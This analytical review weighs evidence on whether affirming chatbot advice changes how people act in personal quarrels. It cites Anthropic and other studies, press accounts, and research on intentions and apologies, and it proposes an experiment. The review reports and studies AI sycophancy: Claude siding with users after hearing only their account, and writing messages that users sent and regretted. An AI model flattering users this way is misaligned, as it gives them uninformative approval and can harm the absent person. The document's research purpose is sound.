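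Among conversations with potential for action distortion, the most common mechanism was complete scripting, in which the AI writes something ready to send. Personal relationships were the most common subject. One group of users asked for help before nearly every message to a romantic interest. The AI supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. These users sent the text with few or no changes and came back for help with the next message.

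Among the roughly 270 actualized cases of action distortion, the paper describes a group of about 50 in which users sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that the AI had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Often the quarrel got worse, or the other person rejected or blocked them. These cases are the study's most direct evidence of conduct because users reported both what they did and how the other person responded.

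This isn't evidence about affirmation alone, however. A chatbot can script a message, meaning write someone's words for them, without affirming the person, and it can affirm them without scripting anything. It might write Nora a graceful apology that Ilan recognizes as not hers, and she might regret sending it even though nobody had told her she was in the right. Or it might tell her she did nothing wrong, and she might then write Ilan a curt message herself. The summary of the 50 cases doesn't indicate how often the AI had also taken the user's side, and the complaint "It wasn't me" could be about the wording as much as the advice.

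Fortune (2025) reports a teenager's story about a friend who had a chatbot write the text that ended his two-year relationship. The teenager found this "a little bit dystopian". The story is secondhand, and the friend may have decided to break up before he asked the chatbot for the text.

The figure of 270 could be too low or too high. To be counted, users had to say in a single conversation that they had acted because of the AI and that they regretted it. Someone who came to regret a message a week later and never told Claude would not be counted, which is why Sharma and colleagues consider their figures a likely lower bound. But their criteria also covered regret about relying on the AI too much, even if the user had sent nothing to anyone.

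Sharma and colleagues also tested this classifier less thoroughly than the others, by adjusting its instructions until it agreed with them on a handful of examples. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the roughly 13,000 conversations with potential for action distortion, about half of the 270 cases would be mistakes. They argue that an error-prone classifier would have produced many false alarms when they searched for those examples.

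The paper describes about 50 cases of actualized reality distortion, in which people came to believe in conspiracies, surveillance or a romantic interest's hidden feelings. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. These cases are harder to apply to quarrels because a belief only counted if it was false. A model can judge that fairly well for a claim about aliens, but not for a claim about a husband's motives when it has only his wife's account.

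### Users who never change their minds

Sharma and colleagues found no actualized cases of value judgment distortion, the type closest to being told one was right. But they counted a case as actualized only if the user adopted a moral view from the AI and later disowned it. Suppose a chatbot tells Nora that she did nothing wrong, and she believes it and never apologizes to Ilan. She would not be counted because she sees nothing to regret, yet the experiments on repair intention give reason to fear this outcome. The researchers accept that people may be affected without realizing it.

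They also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This fits the experimental finding that people rate affirming advisers more highly than disapproving ones, and it comes from people using a real product for their own purposes. But each rating applies to a whole conversation, most users never leave a rating, and nobody rated a less validating version of the same conversation.

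Ratings were below average when users expressed regret about an action or a judgment. This is partly true by definition, since someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs and didn't regret it.

In these rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't determine why. Users may have become more open about personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

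### How often Claude sided with people asking about relationships

The second analysis, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), measures sycophancy itself. Company researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 12% of those, or some 4,500, concerned relationships.

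Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behavior in 25% of the relationship conversations, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. Excluding relationships, the overall rate was about 7%. Relationships made up an eighth of the conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Only spirituality had a higher rate (38%).

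In one common pattern, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In another, it interpreted ordinary friendliness as romantic interest because the user asked it to. Both patterns concern the absent person, whereas the rates from the test datasets in Cheng and colleagues' Study 1 concern the user's own actions, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

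Anthropic suggests that pressure from users partly explains Claude's sycophancy in relationship conversations. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

Pushback can't explain much of the gap, though. If it had the same effect on every topic, the extra pushback in relationship conversations would raise their sycophancy rate by only about half a percentage point. If relationship conversations without pushback had a rate of 9%, those with pushback would need a rate of about 85% to bring the overall rate to 25%, far above the 18% found across guidance conversations with pushback. The link between pushback and sycophancy is also partly a result of the grading, because Claude can only fail to hold its position if someone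 challenges it. Hearing only one side of the story is a more plausible main cause, since the missing side often matters most in a quarrel.

Anthropic used these findings to write training scenarios for two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then tested them on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Each new model continued a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, which makes it harder to change course. In relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

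The test shows that developers can reduce this behavior, but not that the everyday rate fell from 25% to 12.5%, because Anthropic selected conversations in which earlier models had failed. The company acknowledges that many things change between models, so it can't say how much the new training scenarios contributed. It also used one of its own models to grade its products, after checking only a small number of the grades by hand.

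The study doesn't follow anyone beyond the chat. Anthropic writes that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would otherwise have asked. About 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, such as from friends, family or professionals. The company proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance. For quarrels, interviewing the other person as well would be even more useful.

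### Partners on the receiving end

In September 2025, Harrison Dupré, in *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, reported on more than a dozen people who said a chatbot had played a key part in the end of a marriage or long relationship. Most of the people quoted were the partners who hadn't been using it. The journalist also reviewed chat logs, messages between spouses and court records.

One husband said his wife began discussing their marriage with ChatGPT, and arguments they had settled years earlier came back. The marriage fell apart in about four weeks. A woman said her husband answered her with pages of ChatGPT's output defending his point of view. She asked him to explain in his own words what he had learned so they could discuss it.

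In a third case, a woman said that when a couples counselor challenged her then-husband, he countered with what ChatGPT had told him and refused to go back after that session. By her account, he acted on a preference for an affirming adviser, which the experiments recorded mostly as an intention.

Harrison Dupré also obtained a recording of a married couple, two women, in a car with their young children. The driver describes their disputes to ChatGPT in leading terms and asks how a million therapists would see them. The chatbot replies aloud that most marriage therapists would probably consider her wife's behavior "unfair and emotionally harmful". The recording is better evidence than a recollection because it captures the biased question and the use of the answer against a partner. But the wife had already asked for a separation, so the recording doesn't show that the chatbot broke up the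 marriage.

The other stories have the same weakness. People often start asking for advice because a relationship is in trouble, and that trouble could also be the cause of a separation soon afterwards. The first husband's marriage had nearly ended in 2023. He remembers two very good years since then, but his wife may remember them differently. In another case, a wife with bipolar disorder had stopped taking her medication, which could explain much of what followed.

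Nearly all of the former couples were in divorce proceedings, often with custody fights, which gives each side a reason to blame the other's chatbot. The journalist concedes that some of the relationships may have been bad and that the AI's advice to leave may have been sound. The article mostly presents one spouse's side, and the chatbots had mostly received the other's.

Partners of people who consult AI make similar complaints. In The Irish Times' *It's like my husband has got himself an AI therapist* (2026), a wife tells an advice column that AI is very positive with her husband and that she now feels judged by it. She thinks he loves hearing he is in the right. In Bustle's *It's Not You, It's AI*, someone recalls that a partner told ChatGPT "only the bad things" and took problems to it instead of talking them over together. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) quotes a man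 who felt "ambushed with the thoughts and opinions of a robot" during arguments with his girlfriend.

These partners knew about the chatbot. The same paper uses the term *covert triad* for relationships in which one partner secretly consults AI about the other. A partner who doesn't know about the AI can't complain about it to a journalist, so press accounts will overrepresent people who quote it openly. Quoting it may also do harm beyond that of the advice itself. For example, Ilan might forgive Nora for believing she was right, but not for reading him a chatbot's judgment of his character.

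Criticism from a chatbot doesn't always upset the person criticized. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, told the Financial Times that his girlfriend broke up with him by giving him ChatGPT's explanation of how awful his behavior had been. He said it "didn't make me feel too bad" because he didn't think he had behaved badly.

### What therapists and surveys add

Therapists see more couples than a journalist can interview, and they sometimes hear from both partners. *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (2026), an October summary of a report in The Independent, quotes the psychotherapist Elinor Harvey, who had seen a sharp increase over the previous six months in clients who mentioned AI when discussing their relationships. Other therapists warn that quoting a chatbot in an argument can leave the other partner feeling outnumbered.

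Harvey describes how often clients mention AI, which would rise as more people use it even if it had no effect on couples. Therapists also mostly see couples who are already struggling. The warning about being outnumbered matches what several of the divorcing spouses described, but it is a clinical judgment, with no figures on how often this happens or how such quarrels end.

Surveys include people who have never seen a therapist or spoken to a reporter, but they have mostly asked about use and satisfaction. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a May 2026 survey of the 27% of American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these users, 53% turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, which would be about one in seven American adults, and 39% had found its advice on problems in their romantic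 or sexual relationships helpful. People may find advice helpful because it mended a quarrel or because it took their side, and their partners might have answered differently.

*AI in love lives* (CMOtech US, 2026) reports a survey by the company Use Postal that asked about breakups. Of 1,000 American adults in relationships, 16% said they had left someone, or would do so, because a partner used AI-generated advice. Because the figure combines people who had ended a relationship with people who only imagined doing so, it doesn't show how many breakups took place. It also concerns anger at a partner for using AI at all, whatever the AI had advised.

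The Week's *How AI chatbots are ending marriages* reports that the British platform Divorce Online has seen more applications in which clients say chatbot apps created "emotional or romantic attachment". Becoming attached to a chatbot is a different problem from asking one who was right in a disagreement with a spouse.

### Quarrels that ended well

Relationships that improved after a conversation with a chatbot are largely missing from these accounts. Sharma and colleagues designed their categories to find harm, Harrison Dupré looked for breakups, and couples who reconcile have little reason to contact a reporter. The Week does mention the journalist Jessie Hewitson, who asked ChatGPT for help with her "marital niggles", as an example of chatbots getting credit for saving marriages. Some couples also consult a chatbot together. In Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), a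 reporter describes using ChatGPT to mediate a quarrel with her new boyfriend, which at least gives both people a chance to be heard.

*From Content to Strategy* (2026) is an interview study of people who use AI to help them communicate, and it wasn't limited to failed relationships. About half the participants said AI had little or no effect on their relationships. One said it hadn't made her relationship better, "but at least it hasn't made it worse". Others said it had helped them express themselves or understand the other person during a conflict. One man had been heartbroken because he believed others saw him as a burden, and the AI offered him a different way to read the situation.

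These are the users' own accounts, and someone whom a chatbot had wrongly reassured might also report that all was well. Still, these accounts make it unlikely that the marriages described in the press are typical of what happens when people ask AI about their relationships. Some participants noticed that AI often gives positive feedback, saw a risk of relying on it too much, and became more careful about how they used it.

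## Would the stated intentions become conduct, and would repair have been right?

The conversation records show people acting on AI advice, but they have no comparison groups. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues do, but they measured what participants thought they should do, not what they did. Those ratings point to harm only if people who feel less need to apologize actually apologize less, and if the missing apologies were owed and would have helped. Research unrelated to AI suggests that intentions affect conduct and that apologies help, though the effects on relationships would probably be small. Nobody knows how many participants in the live chats owed anyone an apology.

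### From "I should apologize" to an apology

People often fail to do what they intend, which psychologists call the *intention-behavior gap*. Comparing people's intentions with their later behavior doesn't show how much changing an intention changes behavior, because a habit can produce both. For example, someone who has jogged every morning for years intends to jog tomorrow and probably will.

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviews 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group and later measured what people did. On average, the treatments changed intentions by d = 0.66 and behavior by d = 0.36, a little over half as much.

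Later estimates vary. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 25 experiments on exercise or healthy eating, in which intentions changed by 0.64 and behavior by 0.41. In another, of 11 experiments on physical activity, intentions changed by 0.45 and behavior by only 0.15.

In the live chats, repair intention differed between the affirming and disapproving groups by about d = 0.26. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of every 100 people apologize after talking to the disapproving chatbot. The table shows how many would apologize after talking to the affirming one if the same fraction of the effect carried over to apologies as in the figures above.

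| Evidence for the conversion | Change in intention → change in behavior | Implied effect on apologizing | Apologies per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 experiments on many behaviors | 0.66 → 0.36 | 0.14 | 44 |
| 25 experiments on exercise or diet | 0.64 → 0.41 | 0.17 | 43 |
| 11 experiments on physical activity | 0.45 → 0.15 | 0.09 | 47 |
| The 47 experiments, minus other influences | 0.59 → 0.16 | 0.07 | 47 |

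Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments in which the treatment barely changed intentions (0.07), yet behavior still changed by 0.20. Treatments can affect behavior without changing intentions much, for example by making people more confident that they can do something. The last row therefore subtracts these figures from the main ones, which leaves the behavior change that goes with a change in intention. This correction is rough, since the two sets of experiments may differ in other ways.

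A validating chatbot might therefore lead to three to seven fewer apologies per 100 people than a chatbot that tells them they were wrong. The live-chat estimate is uncertain, and its confidence interval, converted at the rate in the first row, gives a range of 41 to 47 apologies.

Apologizing also takes one conversation, whereas exercising takes months of effort, so an intention to apologize should be easier to act on. Conner and Norman report that changing people's attitudes affected things they do rarely, such as cancer screening, more than things they do often, such as eating well. The repair questions were about what participants *should* do. Agreeing that one should apologize is arguably closer to an attitude than to an intention, which Conner and Norman define as a decision or self-instruction to act. In a meta-analysis of 87 treatments that changed attitudes, the average effect was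 0.47 on attitudes and 0.38 on behavior. At that rate, 42 people would apologize instead of 50.

However, participants gave their ratings minutes after the chat, and intentions predict behavior much better when they are stable. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behavior was 0.60 when intentions were stable and 0.27 when they were unstable. Nora, who canceled dinner with her partner Ilan's parents, may close the chat feeling blameless and change her mind after another silent breakfast. Ilan may also bring up the dinner himself, and then her intention matters less than how she answers him.

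Luettgau and colleagues asked people right after a chat with an AI whether they intended to follow its advice. Of the ratings people gave the advice, this one best predicted whether they said two to three weeks later that they had followed it. But both answers were self-reported, and someone who likes to appear consistent would give matching ones.

In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people found the AI's advice much more convincing than a human's (d = 0.91) and trusted the AI more (d = 0.92), yet donated about the same amount with either adviser. The amount they had planned to give before the chat strongly predicted the amount they gave. The experiment shows that large differences in ratings can leave conduct almost unchanged. It doesn't show that people ignore convincing advice, because the AI and human advisers suggested similar amounts.

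### What an apology does for the other person

*The road to forgiveness* (Fehr, Gelfand and Nag, 2010) combined 175 studies, with 26,006 participants, on factors associated with forgiving someone. The correlation between apology and forgiveness was 0.42. If half of all offenders apologized and half of all victims forgave, that correlation would mean that 71% of victims who got an apology forgave the offender, compared with 29% of those who didn't.

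Some of this difference probably has other causes. People may apologize more readily for minor offenses, or to someone they are close to, and in those cases the victim might have forgiven them without an apology. But apologies seem to have an effect of their own. *Revisiting the Power of Apology* (2025), a meta-analysis of 87 articles that included experiments, concluded that apologies promote forgiveness and reduce responses such as aggression and revenge. The results varied with the type of relationship and the context of the offense.

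Suppose affirmation prevents six apologies per 100 people, and apologies account for the whole difference between 71% and 29%. Two or three more people out of 100 would go unforgiven. That is a small effect for one conversation, and an upper estimate for six missing apologies, because some of the correlation between apologizing and being forgiven isn't causal.

An apology is also only one of several influences on forgiveness. Fehr and colleagues found that forgiveness was about as strongly related to the victim's empathy (0.51), to whether the offense seemed intentional (−0.49), and to the victim's anger (−0.41) as to apology. If Ilan thinks Nora had planned all week to skip the dinner, hearing how exhausted she was might help him forgive her more than hearing "sorry" would. Nora could give him that explanation even if she felt entirely in the right, though she could also give it in a way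 that made him angrier.

Some apologies also work better than others. If Nora apologizes because a chatbot told her to, Ilan may doubt that she means it. Some people who sent messages drafted by Claude reported that the recipient rejected them. Forgiveness is a narrower outcome than a better relationship, since Ilan could forgive Nora and still leave, or stay for years without quite forgiving her.

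None of the experiments on affirming advice questioned the absent person, and there seems to be no published experiment on private AI advice that did. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' interviews with 14 people who had recently used AI after quarrelling with their partner by text message. One woman said that her partner's AI, which had only his account, "kept exaggerating and deepening the conflict". She feared that if they both consulted a chatbot, the result would be "two AIs analyzing the conflict rather than two people understanding each other". This is the absent person's view, but it is one woman's impression of conversations she hadn't taken part in.

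Studies of other kinds of AI help have measured both partners. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (Jiang, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 36 couples to one of three chatbots that guided a personal conversation between them. Only the chatbot that prompted partners to support each other reliably increased closeness. In *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026), 18 couples used a chat app that interrupts aggressive messages and suggests rewording them, first in staged conflicts and then for four weeks in real ones. The more empathetic version worked best in the staged conflicts, but a plainer version had advantages in real ones, where people had less attention to spare. In both studies, the couple shared the AI, so neither partner got private advice about the other.

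### Was an apology due?

No independent party judged the conflicts discussed in the live chats, so a weaker intention to repair the relationship could be a mistake for some participants and an improvement for others.

Suppose Ilan stops speaking for days whenever Nora says no to him, and she always apologizes just to end the silence. A chatbot that makes her less willing to apologize this time may help her. The same effect may help people who apologize for everything, and especially people whose partners mistreat them and then blame them for it.

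Cheng and colleagues argue that unwarranted affirmation still does harm. They write that the point of seeking advice is to get a perspective that challenges one's biases and reveals blind spots. Uncritical affirmation that looks neutral may leave users worse off than if they had not sought advice.

This argument holds even if the user is right. The affirming chatbot had instructions to approve of whatever the participant had done, so its approval contained no information about the quarrel. If that approval makes Nora more confident, she still has no better grounds for her belief than before.

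That is a fair criticism of the chatbot, but it doesn't show that participants ended up with worse judgments. The disapproving chatbot also kept to a single verdict, the opposite one. Cheng and colleagues write that affirmation can "distort judgment", but measuring a distortion requires knowing the right answer, and they had no right answer for the live chats.

The invented numbers below show why this matters. Judges who have heard both sides of two quarrels rate how right each user was, giving one user 3 out of 7 and the other 6. In each row, affirmation raises users' own ratings of how right they were by one point on average, about the same as the difference between the groups in Study 3.

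| What affirmation does | User the judges rate at 3 | User the judges rate at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects excessive self-blame | 2 → 3 | 5 → 6 |
| Makes both users too lenient with themselves | 3 → 4 | 6 → 7 |
| Makes the two cases harder to tell apart | 3 → 5 | 6 → 6 |

The average doesn't separate these cases. The last may be the most worrying, because users whose confidence no longer depends on what happened can't tell when they should apologize.

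There is some reason to think that validating advice makes users too lenient on themselves rather than correcting excessive self-blame. Maier and colleagues cite research showing that people choose between definitions of fairness in a self-serving way. If most people enter a quarrel already too sure of themselves, making them surer will usually be a mistake. But the screening for Study 3 favored people who remembered hurting someone unintentionally, and some of them may have blamed themselves too much.

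In a basically good relationship, an unnecessary apology does little harm, while withholding one that is due can prolong a quarrel. That favors apologizing when in doubt. The case for apologizing is weaker when one person always gives in, because each unnecessary apology then reinforces the pattern.

Repair doesn't require admitting fault, either. One of the three repair questions asks whether participants should do something to make the situation better. Nora could be right about the dinner and still do well to speak first. For participants like her, a lower score could reflect a real loss even if they owed no apology. The published average combines all three questions, so readers can't tell how much each contributed to the drop in the score.

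The live chats give good reason to distrust a chatbot that approves of everything, but they are much weaker evidence that its users judged their own quarrels less accurately. The vignettes are better evidence of misjudgment, but only to the extent that the Reddit forum's verdicts were right.

### Who took part

Cheng and colleagues recruited American adults who were fluent in English, about 54% of them women. Ibrahim and colleagues also recruited American adults online.

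Random assignment makes the comparisons within these groups sound, but it doesn't show that the results would hold elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their findings probably reflect dominant American norms. Cultures can differ on what counts as being in the wrong, who should speak first after a quarrel and whether an apology needs words. In a family that expects the younger person to apologize regardless of fault, a chatbot's verdict might change how much she resents apologizing but not whether she does it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the effects could even reverse where norms about social support differ.

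The samples also leave out teenagers, who do use chatbots for personal support and may have less experience of quarrels to judge the advice by. The researchers also chose when participants talked to a chatbot, whereas in ordinary life people choose for themselves, often while still upset. Someone who opens a chatbot just after a fight may want reassurance much more than someone recalling an old conflict for a paid survey, and may also be less able to question it.

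Even a perfectly representative sample of Americans wouldn't fix this last problem. Researchers would have to reach people during their quarrels.

### A study that would close the gaps

A single experiment could test whether affirmation changes conduct, whether the other person notices, and whether the change was for the better. It might work like this:

1. Researchers recruit pairs of people who are in regular contact, such as couples, siblings and close friends. Each person consents separately, and the researchers exclude relationships with violence, as Zhang and colleagues did in their study of couples.
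2. When a pair has a quarrel, both people privately describe it in an app and rate how far they were in the right and what they intend to do.
3. The app picks one of them at random. It then randomly gives that person an affirming chatbot, a neutral chatbot or no advice. The other person doesn't learn which.
4. Three days, two weeks and two months later, both people separately report whether anyone apologized, whether the apology seemed sincere, whether they have forgiven each other and how the relationship is going.
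5. Independent judges read both descriptions from step 2, without knowing who talked to which chatbot, and decide whether the chosen person owed the other one anything.

The main outcome would be whether the absent person reports receiving an apology, with separate results for quarrels in which the judges thought one was due and quarrels in which they didn't. Fewer apologies in the first group would be evidence of harm, but fewer in the second could be an improvement, particularly if the absent person was no less satisfied two months later. The ratings in step 2 would also show who changed their mind.

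The affirming chatbot could be an ordinary commercial one if the researchers first check that it still affirms users often enough. Using one would make the results more relevant and would be easier to justify ethically than using a chatbot instructed to approve of everything.

The study would need about 1,100 quarrels in each of three groups, or 3,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50 apologies per 100 quarrels to 44. If each pair reported four quarrels over several months, about 825 pairs would be enough, assuming that quarrels within a pair are no more alike than quarrels from different pairs. Paying both members of each pair for three hours of work would cost about $60,000 at $12 an hour, the rate Ibrahim and colleagues typically paid.

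The difference between affirming and neutral advice could well be smaller than six apologies per 100. Detecting a difference of three would take about four times as many quarrels. Researchers could reduce that number by having the absent person rate the other's efforts to make up on a detailed scale, instead of only reporting whether they apologized. They could also assign the same pair to different groups for different quarrels and compare results within each pair, though advice about one quarrel might affect how the pair handles the next.

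Each part of this design has a precedent, though not at the same scale. Jiang and colleagues randomized couples, and Chan and colleagues followed couples through real conflicts, but both studies were small. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of a much larger sample until the follow-up, but they enrolled individuals. Keeping both members of a pair for two months would be harder, especially if they split up, and answers from the pairs that split up would matter most.

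Some people in the no-advice group would ask a chatbot anyway. The researchers could ask them not to and check afterwards, but any who still did would make the groups look more alike. Two people who sign up for a study together probably get along better than average. Both would also know that AI might be involved, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when someone secretly consults a chatbot about a partner.
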